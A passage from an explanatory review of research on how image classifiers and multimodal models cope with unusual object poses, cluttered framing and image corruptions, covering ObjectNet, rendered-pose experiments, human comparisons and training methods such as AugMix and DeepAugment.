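or about 7 percentage points. The expected distance between the highest and lowest of four such measurements is 2.059 standard errors, a multiplier listed in O’Reilly's *Table of Control Chart Constants*. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap of about 15 points, which is what Barbu and colleagues reported for rooms.

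The estimate is too high for classes on which the network almost always fails, because an accuracy of 5% varies little by chance, and too low for the smallest classes, one of which has only 55 pictures.

The calculation does not rule out an effect of the controls. Real and chance differences do not simply add together, so there can be a real effect even when the observed gap is only slightly larger than chance alone would produce. Suppose chance alone would produce a gap of 12 points for rooms. An observed gap of 15 would then be compatible with real differences large enough to produce a gap of about 9 by themselves.

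The evidence for an effect of viewpoint is stronger. With three viewpoints, each group has about 55 pictures, the standard error is about 6 points and the multiplier is 1.693, so chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points. The reported gap is 15. The same calculation doesn't work for rotation, because fifty rotations leave about three pictures in each group, and chance alone would put the best group about 90 points above the worst. The reported 20-point gap must come from a coarser grouping, which the paper's text does not explain.

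*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for people who write or review research papers, describes the general error as circular analysis, in which researchers use one set of data to sort cases into groups and then use the same data to measure the gap between them. Researchers could avoid the error here with the usual fix, which is to rank the rooms on half of each class's pictures and measure the gap on the other half. A ranking that came only from luck would then give a gap near zero.

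Circularity also weakens Barbu and colleagues' finding that accuracy was "mostly restored" to its ImageNet level when they kept only the settings on which the network did well. One of the paper's reviewers thought this ruled out other causes of the drop, such as lighting. But with 600 combinations of settings and about 160 pictures in a class, choosing the settings where a network succeeds is close to choosing the pictures it got right. Some of the recovery would have appeared even if the settings had no effect on accuracy.

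The team's other argument for the controls came from fine-tuning, which means training a finished network a little further on new images. In a single exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet, they retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the pictures and tested the network on the rest.

| ObjectNet training images per class | Accuracy, classes shared with ImageNet | Accuracy, all 313 classes |
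|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

Training on eight images per class raised accuracy by 10 points on ObjectNet, compared with about 37 points on 11 other datasets in an earlier survey. Barbu and colleagues concluded that the difficulty came from the controls, not from some peculiarity of the images that a network could soon learn. The comparison is not quite even, since the gains on the other datasets seem to be measured from networks trained on one image per class, while ResNet-152 had already been trained on the 113 shared classes.

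The experiment is evidence against mismatched labels as the main cause, because retraining the last layer can correct those directly. It is weaker evidence about the effects of phone cameras, dim rooms and unfamiliar objects, because the last layer only combines features from the earlier layers, which stayed unchanged after ImageNet training. If those features worked poorly on dim phone pictures, progress would have been just as slow. MIT CSAIL's account calls the improvement after training on half the data slight, which understates a rise from 29 to 50%.

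### Cropping the pictures to the object

Framing could also explain part of the drop. ImageNet photographs often show a single object close up, while an ObjectNet photograph may show a banana on a counter among other things. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) argued that Barbu and colleagues had given whole scenes to networks designed to name one object. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 pictures from the shared classes, then ran six networks on the full pictures and on the contents of the boxes.

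The boxes raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. For bananas, it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. However, Borji's scores on full pictures were lower than the published ones, and the reason was unclear because the original code was not yet available. Measured against the published scores, the boxes recovered only 10 to 15 points of the 40 to 45 point drop. Borji concluded that even if boxes added 30 points to the best published results, a gap of at least 15 points would remain.

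Cropping removes other objects and makes the target larger, but it also cuts away most of the background, one of the three properties that ObjectNet varies. Some of Borji's gain may therefore come from the background effect that Barbu and colleagues had described. The comparison also used cropped ObjectNet pictures but uncropped ImageNet ones, although closer framing can raise ImageNet scores too.

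Later work supports the concern about framing. The standard way to prepare a picture for an ImageNet network is to shrink it until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keep the central 224-pixel square. For a phone picture with sides in the ratio 9:16, that square contains only about 43% of the picture. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine crop positions at many levels of zoom, and counted a position as successful if any zoom level there gave the right answer. The worst position scored about 23 points below the centre on ObjectNet, but no more than about 5 points below it on ImageNet. For nearly all the networks, enlarging the middle of each ObjectNet picture improved the score. A network could therefore do better on ObjectNet by focusing on the centre of the picture, without getting any better at recognising objects in unusual poses.

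ResNet-50 scored 36.2% on ObjectNet in these tests with the standard crop. The score rose to 69.6% when a picture counted as correct if any of 36 selected crops gave the right label. That figure is an upper limit and not a real accuracy, since reaching it would require knowing which crop to trust. Even picking 36 different classes at random from the 113 would include the right one 32% of the time. With the standard crop, ResNet-50 still scored 7 points more than the 29% that Barbu and colleagues had reported for ResNet-152, a larger network. Differences in training, image preparation or class lists can evidently shift an ObjectNet score by several points, so it is unwise to compare figures from separate papers closely.

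Another way to deal with cluttered scenes is to use an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, took two detectors trained on the COCO image collection and ran them on 5,875 ObjectNet pictures from 29 classes. Average precision, which here also depends on how well the boxes fit, fell from 51.2 on COCO to 23.9 on ObjectNet for one detector and from 49.1 to 20.3 for the other. Both scores dropped by more than half even though nearly all the ObjectNet targets were large by COCO's standards, which should have made them easier to find. However, the comparison also involves different classes and cameras.

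While drawing the boxes, Borji found pictures that were difficult for other reasons. A pillow, a skirt and a tray had the wrong labels. Hands covered much of some objects, and one pet food container was recognisable only from the writing on it. Some classes, such as padlocks and combination locks, were easy to mix up. Borji did not count these cases, so their share of the errors is unknown.

### How well people recognise the same objects

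Barbu and colleagues reported a preliminary human accuracy of about 95%, which suggests that most of the photographs are recognisable. Seven annotators said which objects were present in each scene. As Borji pointed out, the networks had a different task. The annotators could name several objects, which gave them more chances to include the right one, and they did not have to pick from ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

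A much larger study from the same group, *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), measured how long people need to see a picture to recognize the object in it. It used 2,415 ObjectNet pictures and 2,356 ImageNet pictures from 50 shared classes, all cropped to the object. Each picture appeared on the screen for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A scrambled image followed immediately to stop the viewer from processing the picture further, and the viewer then chose one of the 50 class names. The online experiment collected 200,382 answers, with seven people seeing each picture at each duration. A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which more than half of its viewers chose the correct class.

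By this measure, the two collections were about equally hard. Most pictures in both were easy, and few needed long viewing. In a laboratory check with 12 people and 200 of the pictures, accuracy was close to 100% when people had 10 seconds to look. ObjectNet's unusual poses and rooms therefore did not make its objects noticeably harder for people to recognize, at least after cropping.

The networks' results were very different. The table gives ResNet-152's accuracy on the cropped pictures, grouped by the time people needed.

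| Minimum viewing time for people | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 milliseconds | 93.8% | 85.5% | 8.3 |
| 50 milliseconds | 96.4% | 83.8% | 12.6 |
| 100 milliseconds | 93.7% | 68.7% | 25.0 |
| 150 milliseconds | 86.8% | 60.4% | 26.4 |
| 250 milliseconds | 78.5% | 46.0% | 32.5 |
| 10 seconds | 72.7% | 30.7% | 42.0 |

These figures answer part of Borji's objection, because the ImageNet pictures were cropped here too. The gap remained despite the close framing, even for objects that people recognised in a fiftieth of a second. For objects that took people more than a quarter of a second to recognise, the gap was as large as the original drop of 40 to 45 points. Most pictures in both collections are easy, so an average score mostly reflects the top rows of the table.

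Mayo and colleagues selected ObjectNet pictures in which the cropped object was centred and clear, but did not filter the ImageNet pictures. This should have helped the networks on ObjectNet and so narrowed the gaps. It also means that the human results do not cover the unclear photographs that Borji found. Before testing, the team fine-tuned ResNet-152 to the 50 classes using ImageNet's training and validation images, and the ImageNet test pictures came from that same validation set. If the validation images were used for training, and not only to monitor progress, the ImageNet scores are too high and the gaps are too wide.

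The cropped pictures still differ in pose, lighting, camera and the objects themselves, so the table cannot show how much each contributes to the loss. Measuring the effect of pose alone requires pictures of the same object at different angles, with everything else kept the same.

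## Experiments that isolate object pose

A renderer, a program that draws an image from a three-dimensional model, can turn an object to any angle without changing its surface, lighting or background. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used one in *Strike (with) a Pose*, the year before ObjectNet appeared, to look for poses in which ImageNet classifiers misidentify objects.

### Searching for poses that fool a classifier

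The team bought about 100 3D models and kept the best 30, each from a different ImageNet class. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus, and ten were street items, such as a traffic light. The team used a plain background in ImageNet's average colour so that scenery could not help a classifier identify the object. To check that the images were realistic enough, the team first rendered each object upright from 36 ordinary views. The Inception-v3 network classified 83.23% of these correctly, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs.

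Each pose was defined by three rotation angles and three position coordinates, including distance from the camera. When Alcorn and colleagues picked all six values at random, Inception-v3 correctly classified only 3.09% of the poses for the median object. Distance contributed to this result as well as rotation. Some random positions put the object so far away that it was tiny, and most of the correct answers came from closer positions. The team had no human scores, so nobody knows how many of the poses a person could have recognised.

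In a second test, the team changed one parameter at a time. For each object, they took 100 poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and gave one parameter 100 new random values. Yaw turns an upright object as if on a turntable, while pitch and roll tip it over. The figures are medians.

| Parameter changed | Error rate after the change | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
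| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% in apparent size |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

Rotating an object about a single axis was enough to make the network fail most of the time. The smallest changes are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the starting poses came from the random search and the network could probably barely recognise many of them.

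The team also searched for poses that would produce a particular wrong answer. Write $\mathbf{w}$ for the six parameters, $R(\mathbf{w})$ for the rendered picture and $f_t$ for the probability that the network gives to a wrong class $t$. The search looks for

$$\mathbf{w}^*=\arg\max_{\mathbf{w}} f_t(R(\mathbf{w})).$$

The program moved each parameter slightly up and down, rendered the object again and took a step in the direction that raised $f_t$. After 100 steps, it had produced the chosen wrong label in 92% of attempts, against 78% for random search. The targets were the 50 wrong labels that the classifier already gave each object most often, which made the task easier.

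AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4% of them. This is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it seems, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses. The wrong labels usually differed too, with AlexNet giving the same one as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of cases and ResNet-50 in 27.7%.

Adding misclassified poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training images cut its error on new poses of those objects from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, error fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. Training on upside-down images of one bus, for example, did little to help AlexNet recognize another bus upside down.

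### Unseen combinations of object and viewpoint

Thirty objects offer little variety, so a more varied training set might have given better results. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested this in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*. CNNs are convolutional neural networks, such as AlexNet and ResNet. The researchers asked whether a network that has seen one car only from the front, and another only from the side, can recognise the first car from the side.

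One of their collections, iLab-2M, contains photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. The team used six categories and six horizontal angles, for 36 combinations, and held out six that included each category and each angle once. They trained networks from scratch to name both the category and the angle. They kept the training set at 70,000 images as they increased the number of combinations in it. A second collection, Biased-Cars, contains rendered street scenes with five car models seen from five ranges of angles.

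Networks trained on more combinations of category and angle did much better on the held-out combinations. They did slightly worse on new images of the combinations they had trained on, because the task had become more varied. A developer who measured accuracy only on those new images would have preferred the less varied training set. The improvement also appeared when the team added the closest angles first and the most distant last, so it did not depend on the new training angles being close to the missing ones. These scores combine accuracy on category and angle, and accuracy on category alone did not rise at every step.

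Giving the two tasks to separate networks also helped a great deal with unseen combinations, even when the separate networks had an eighth as many neurons as the shared one. On familiar combinations the shared network was as good or slightly better. Madan and colleagues explain the difference by neurons that respond to one category from every angle. Let $a_{ij}$ be a neuron's average activity for category $i$ at viewpoint $j$, scaled from 0 to 1, and let $i^*$ be the category that activates it most. With $\hat a$ for its mean activity on that category and $\bar a$ for its mean activity on the others, its selectivity and invariance are

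$$S=\frac{\hat a-\bar a}{\hat a+\bar a},\qquad I=1-\big(\max_j a_{i^*j}-\min_j a_{i^*j}\big).$$

The specialisation score is $\sqrt{SI}$, which is high only if the neuron both prefers one category and ignores the angle. A corresponding score covers neurons that respond to the angle and ignore the category. Typical scores, like accuracy, rose with the variety of the training set and were higher in separate networks. This correlation does not establish that specialised neurons cause better recognition.

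### Angle, background and size

ObjectNet has too few pictures of each rotation to show which angles cause the most trouble. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) measured this with a set of rendered images called ObjectPose. It has 17 objects, including a fire engine, a park bench and a hammerhead shark. Each appears at 180 angles about each of three axes, against three backgrounds (two photographs of suitable places and plain grey), for a total of 27,540 pictures. The pictures within 10 degrees of upright served as the comparison, and in these ResNet-50 recognised each object more than 90% of the time.

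All 38 networks did worse on the other poses. Top-1 accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points, with an average drop of 29.5. The smallest drop was for an EfficientNet trained on an extra 300 million images. Every network was least accurate when the object was rotated 90 degrees in depth, where only one end of a cannon or bicycle may be visible. Rotating the object within the image plane, like a picture hanging crooked on a wall, lowered accuracy slightly less for most networks.

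The weaker networks relied partly on the background to classify objects correctly. They were more accurate when only the object was rotated than when the whole image was, and their accuracy fell when only the background was rotated. The best networks were more accurate when the object and background were rotated together.

Abbas and Deny also made the objects smaller while turning them about all three axes. Accuracy on these objects was 24.5 to 78.2 percentage points lower than on upright objects at normal size. For most networks, it was close to the accuracy on turned objects multiplied by the accuracy on shrunken ones. For example, a network that is right on 80% of turned objects and 70% of shrunken ones would be right on about 56% of objects that are both turned and shrunken. If this rule also holds for real photographs, which the experiment did not test, moderate losses from pose, distance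 and lighting could together produce a drop as large as ObjectNet's.

The networks lost less accuracy on real objects than on rendered ones. Abbas and Deny tested them on about 10,000 frames from CO3D, a collection of videos that people made while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs gathered to resemble ImageNet. Someone who walks around a chair films its back and sides but seldom its underside, so the rendered tests probably overstate the losses for objects that stay upright. But an average over a whole video can hide low accuracy on some frames. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) separated the stable views in CO3D from the unusual and ambiguous ones, and found that accuracy fell sharply on the unusual and ambiguous views.

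### A random view against the best of twelve

The largest test of this kind covers about 47,000 objects in 1,156 categories. In *Objaverse*, Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues (2022) collected the objects from an online marketplace for 3D models and rendered each at 12 random rotations on a plain background. They tested seven CLIP models, which learn from captioned web images and classify a picture by comparing it with the category names.

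The models classified 21.4 to 32.9% of the pictures correctly. They classified at least one of an object's 12 pictures correctly for 43.9 to 52.3% of the objects. Deitke and colleagues treated the second score as an estimate of accuracy on ordinary views, and took the gap between the two scores, 17.8 to 23.3 percentage points, as the accuracy lost to unusual views.

Scoring each object by the best of its 12 views is generous because it counts lucky guesses, as does taking the best of 36 crops on ObjectNet. Dividing the average accuracy over all 12 views by this best-view score measures consistency more directly. Models recognised an object in about half to two-thirds of its 12 pictures if they recognised it in any. Each model failed to recognise around half the objects from any angle, so rotation was not the only difficulty.

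### People and networks on the same rotated objects

None of these experiments tested people, and some rotated objects are hard for anyone to recognize. For example, a hammerhead shark looks like any other shark when its head is out of sight. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) therefore tested people and networks on the same pictures in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*.

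The researchers chose 51 ImageNet classes and found one three-dimensional model for each. They used only objects that EfficientNet, the best network on ObjectPose, recognised upright. They then rendered 180 random rotations of each object without a background, and kept one that EfficientNet classified correctly and one that it misclassified. EfficientNet classified every rotation of six objects correctly, so the final set had 51 upright pictures, 51 correctly classified rotated pictures and 45 misclassified ones.

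Each trial offered two names, one of them correct, so guessing would score 50%. The other name was EfficientNet's wrong answer if it had misclassified the image, and usually its second choice if it had been right. For example, the alternative was "rifle" for an upright cannon and "guillotine" for the misclassified rotation.

Half of the 24 participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. A flickering coloured checkerboard followed immediately, and then the two names appeared. Everyone then repeated the test with no time limit. The study also tested five networks trained only for image classification, SigLIP (a newer CLIP-type model) and six multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, on the same pictures.

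| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
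| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

The classifiers scored between 91.1% and 100% on objects within 10 degrees of upright, so the artificial look of the pictures does not explain the drop in their scores. A more serious concern is that nearly half of the rotated pictures were chosen because a network had failed on them, which puts other networks at a disadvantage if they tend to make the same mistakes.

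Ollikka and colleagues left EfficientNet out of the comparison and scored the rotated pictures it had got wrong separately from those it had got right. The remaining five classifiers averaged 54.2% on the first group and 80.0% on the second, while people with unlimited time were almost always right on both. People therefore still lead on the pictures EfficientNet got right, a selection that should, if anything, have favoured the networks, but their lead shrinks from about 32 points to about 20. The wrong answer choices still came from EfficientNet, so they may have misled other networks more than people.

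The 67.1% average also gives too much weight to the failures, which make up 47% of the rotated pictures. Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%, which is its drop on ObjectPose. If failures made up about 15% of the rotated pictures, the classifiers' average would be roughly 76%.

Among the multimodal models, only the two Gemini models came close to people. Their scores were nearly the same on both kinds of rotated picture, whereas GPT-4o scored 18 points lower and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 32 points lower on those that EfficientNet had missed. With 96 rotated pictures, one point is about one picture, so the order of GPT-4o and SigLIP means little. On the pictures that EfficientNet had missed, rewording the question lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

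Nobody outside Google can say why Gemini did so well. It may have trained on more pictures of rotated objects, or on these same objects, which were available online. Unlike the image classifiers, the multimodal models could also reconsider the picture in light of the two names. That advantage can't fully explain Gemini's result, because both Claude models had it too and did worse than the average classifier.

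### What the effect of viewing time suggests

When shown rotated objects for 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate as the five classifiers. The same brief exposure reduced their accuracy on upright objects by only 8 points, so recognizing an object in an unusual pose seems to require some processing that an upright one mostly does not. Abbas and Deny mention older experiments that fit this, in which people took steadily longer to name an object the further it was rotated from upright.

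Ollikka and colleagues suggest three explanations. The brain may need longer to gather enough visual evidence. Signals may need to pass back and forth between visual areas, a process called recurrence, and the checkerboard would interrupt this. Or the visual areas may need to exchange signals with other brain regions, including those that direct the eyes from one part of the object to another. The third process probably starts only after about 150 milliseconds, so it cannot explain the rise from 69.8% at 40 milliseconds to 88.4% at 150.

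The experiment cannot distinguish between the first two explanations because it measured people's answers, not their brain activity. The comparison with unlimited time is also less controlled than the one between 40 and 150 milliseconds, because in the unlimited session people had already seen the pictures once and the two names were on the screen from the start. Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier glimpse to have made little difference.

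A similar score does not mean that people under time pressure recognise objects as the networks do. To compare mistakes, the team used error consistency, which measures how often two viewers are right or wrong on the same pictures beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures that both viewers get right or both get wrong, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the viewers' accuracies. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time would match on 58% of pictures by chance. If they matched on 79%, $\kappa$ would be 0.5.

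The classifiers' errors were more consistent with one another than with the errors of people who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds. Networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while people could tell from the overall shape that it wasn't one. People confused a jellyfish with a lampshade, which the networks did not do. The choice of pictures probably exaggerates the contrast, because the team sorted them by whether EfficientNet classified them correctly, which made one group easy for networks and the other hard.

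*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) weakens the case that networks need recurrence to match people. It tested VGGT, a network that processes its input in a single pass from the first layer to the last. Trials that VGGT could solve only in its later layers also took people longer, with a correlation of 0.796 between layer and response time. The task concerned three-dimensional shape, not the names of objects, but the result shows that a network without recurrence can reproduce the pattern of human response times, so the pattern alone is not evidence that recurrence is necessary.

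### Newer models

The multimodal models that Ollikka and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores do not show how well current models perform. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of how well multimodal language models from 2025 or 2026 name objects rotated in depth.

Recent studies of rotation mostly measure skills other than naming rotated objects. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether models can identify how an image has been rotated. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), 12 models could usually tell whether an object had turned between two views (87.8% average accuracy), but not by how much. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that many models could read an image rotated by 180 degrees but could almost never predict from the original alone what the rotated image would show. A model could fail at these tasks and still name a rotated object correctly,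 since naming a cup does not require working out its angle. The finding that many models can read rotated images is more relevant, but those images were rotated within the image plane, which was the easier kind of rotation for most networks in ObjectPose.

The closest recent evidence comes from *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025), which tests a method that generates new views of the object in a picture and classifies the one that looks most typical. The method raised accuracy on the worst viewpoints of Objaverse objects from 12.0% to 62.0%. The researchers ranked viewpoints by the probability the classifier assigned to the correct answer, so the 12.0% describes its worst cases, not a typical unusual view.

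## Training methods that raised ImageNet-C scores, and how far the gains reached

Distortions are much easier to produce than new views of an object, since a short program can add them to any training photograph. Between 2018 and 2020, several teams trained ResNet-50 on edited pictures and lowered its mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to as little as 53.6. Most teams kept the benchmark's 15 corruptions out of training, as Hendrycks and Dietterich had asked. Researchers came to disagree about whether those corruptions were still new to the networks.

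### Stylized ImageNet and the texture account

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, traced part of the networks' weakness to a reliance on texture, the fine pattern of an object's surface. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images. Most combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people and four networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 42.9% of AlexNet's and 22.1% of ResNet-50's.

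Noise and snow can ruin a texture while leaving the object's outline visible, so they should reduce accuracy more in a network that relies on texture than in one that relies on shape. To discourage reliance on texture, the team built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A repainted cat keeps its shape, but brush strokes replace the texture of its fur. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet and 10.0% on the stylised version, so the repainting removed most of the useful local detail.

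Training on the ordinary and stylised images together lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 69.3 and improved results on every corruption except zoom blur and brightness. It is less certain that the improvement came from relying less on texture. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images alone chose shape over texture 81% of the time, yet its mCE was 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's.

That network was also less accurate on clean images, at 60.2% compared with the ordinary network's 76.1%. Converting the scores back to plain error rates shows that corruption lowered its accuracy by about 21 points and the ordinary network's by about 37. This gives the texture account some support, because the network that preferred shapes lost less. But it didn't classify more of the corrupted images correctly than the ordinary network did, and the mixed training may have worked partly because it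 made the training images more varied.

### Training on noise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and their co-authors had found that training on one kind of noise did not help with others. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got a better result by fine-tuning a trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise added to half the images in each batch. Of the noise strengths they tried, a standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best, well above the 0.38 used at ImageNet-C's highest severity.

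Noise training raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%. Because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions, Rusak and colleagues also reported the average without the three noise corruptions. That average rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, so the training also improved accuracy on blur, weather and digital corruptions, but by less than half the overall gain.

Speckle noise is not among the 15 corruptions, so the benchmark's rules allow training on it. Training on speckle noise raised accuracy on the benchmark's three noise corruptions from about 27% to 54%, but raised average accuracy on the other twelve corruptions by only about two points. The mCE fell from 76.7 to about 68, mostly because those three noises are similar to speckle noise.

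The team then replaced the fixed noise with noise that a second small network, the generator, learned to make as harmful as possible. With $\theta$ for the classifier's parameters, $\phi$ for the generator's and $L$ for the classifier's loss, the two networks compete over

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big],\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\epsilon,$$

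where $\epsilon$ fixes the total strength of the noise $\delta$. Unlike an ordinary adversarial perturbation, the noise does not depend on the picture. The classifier also trained on noise from earlier versions of the generator, so that it would not forget how to handle them. In one version the generator chose the noise for each pixel independently, and in another, neighbouring pixels could share a pattern. The second version looked a little like snow, and the classifier trained on it did better on snow (39% against 36%). On the twelve corruptions other than noise, though, the two versions scored 47.7% and 47.0%, hardly different from the 47.1% of well-tuned Gaussian noise.

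### AugMix

Instead of one well-chosen distortion, AugMix uses many mild ones. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, described the following procedure for each training picture:

1. Make three copies and put each through a chain of one to three random edits, such as rotating the picture, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of colour levels.
2. Average the three results, using random weights.
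3. Average that blend with the original picture, again using a random weight.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second blend.
5. Train the network to label the original correctly and to give similar answers for the original and both blends.

With $x$ for the original, the first three steps produce

$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x).$$

If $m$ is 0.4 and the weights $w_i$ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original supplies 40% of the final picture and the three chains supply 30%, 18% and 12%. Blending can produce a wide variety of pictures while keeping the object recognisable, whereas a long chain of edits soon makes a picture unrecognisable.

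The fifth step adds a penalty to the usual loss. Write $p$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the class probabilities that the network gives to the original and the two blends, and $M$ for their average. The network minimises

$$L(p,y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,M)\Big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero only when all three predictions agree.

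The team tested these parts in different combinations on the small images of CIFAR-10-C. A standard network had an error of 26.9%. Random chains of edits alone cut this to 17.0%, and chains with the penalty cut it to 14.7%. Blending the chains without the penalty gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. On ImageNet-C, the full method lowered the mCE of the team's own ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4. It also lowered error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%.

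Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues left out edits that overlap with the benchmark, including noise, blur and changes to contrast and brightness. Rusak and colleagues pointed out that the remaining edits could still resemble the test corruptions. For example, an image with fewer colour levels looks rather like one with heavy JPEG compression.

### DeepAugment

DeepAugment produces stranger distortions by damaging a network that takes in a picture and outputs another. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) used two such networks, one that compresses and restores images and one that enlarges them and fills in detail. As a training picture passed through, they randomly set some of the network's weights to zero, reversed their signs, or altered the signals between layers. The output was a warped or discoloured version in which the object usually remained recognisable.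 They saved one distorted copy of the training set from each network and trained ResNet-50 on both copies and the originals.

DeepAugment alone reached an mCE of 60.4. Adding AugMix lowered it to 53.6, which suggests that the two methods supply different kinds of variety. The compression network alone gave 67.0, and the enlarging network alone gave 64.0. With the compression network, corruption error on JPEG compression was 78, no better than the 77 of ordinary training, although one might expect that network to prepare a classifier for JPEG files.

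The next table compares the methods on ResNet-50. The adversarial noise row comes from Rusak and colleagues and uses their version with shared patterns. The other rows come from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, who retested earlier methods and compared them with the standard network. The last five columns are corruption errors, so lower is better.

| Training | Clean error | mCE | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Fog | Contrast | Pixelation |
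|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 76.7 | 80 | 78 | 66 | 71 | 77 |
| Ordinary and stylised images | 25.4 | 69.3 | 66 | 69 | 65 | 66 | 62 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 68.3 | 51 | 77 | 66 | 70 | 72 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 | 67 | 59 | 65 | 57 | 60 |
| Adversarial noise | 23.9 | 63 | 39 | 73 | 68 | 69 | 63 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 | 49 | 65 | 58 | 61 | 48 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 | 46 | 50 | 54 | 48 | 43 |

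Clean error hardly changed, so better recognition of clean pictures does not explain these gains. The methods that score between 63 and 70 also reach their averages in very different ways. Adversarial noise halves the corruption error on Gaussian noise but does slightly worse than ordinary training on fog. AugMix gains much less on noise and much more on motion blur and contrast. (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues also tried several methods on undistorted photographs from new sources, with mixed results.)

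### Why a method can help with noise and hurt with fog

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explained such differences through spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad waves that carry gradual changes, such as a sky darkening towards the top, and high frequencies are fine ripples that carry detail from one pixel to the next. Most of the energy in a natural photograph is at low frequencies.

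To classify a corruption $C$, the team took the difference between the corrupted picture and the original and measured how much of it was high-frequency:

$$\frac{\|H(C(x)-x)\|^2}{\|C(x)-x\|^2},$$

where $H$ removes the low frequencies. Noise scores high on this measure, while fog and reduced contrast, which change large areas together, score low.

The team also added waves to test pictures, one frequency at a time. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise made it much more reliable at high frequencies and a little less reliable at the lowest ones. The proposed explanation is that noise ruins fine detail, so a network trained on it learns to ignore detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb.

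If that is right, filtering the pictures should have similar effects without any noise training. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on corruptions applied in memory. Two of the networks received only filtered pictures. AutoAugment is a set of edits that an automatic search selected to improve clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Gaussian noise training | High frequencies removed | Low frequencies removed | AutoAugment |
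|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% | 58.0% |
| Frosted glass | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 34.6% | 50.7% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
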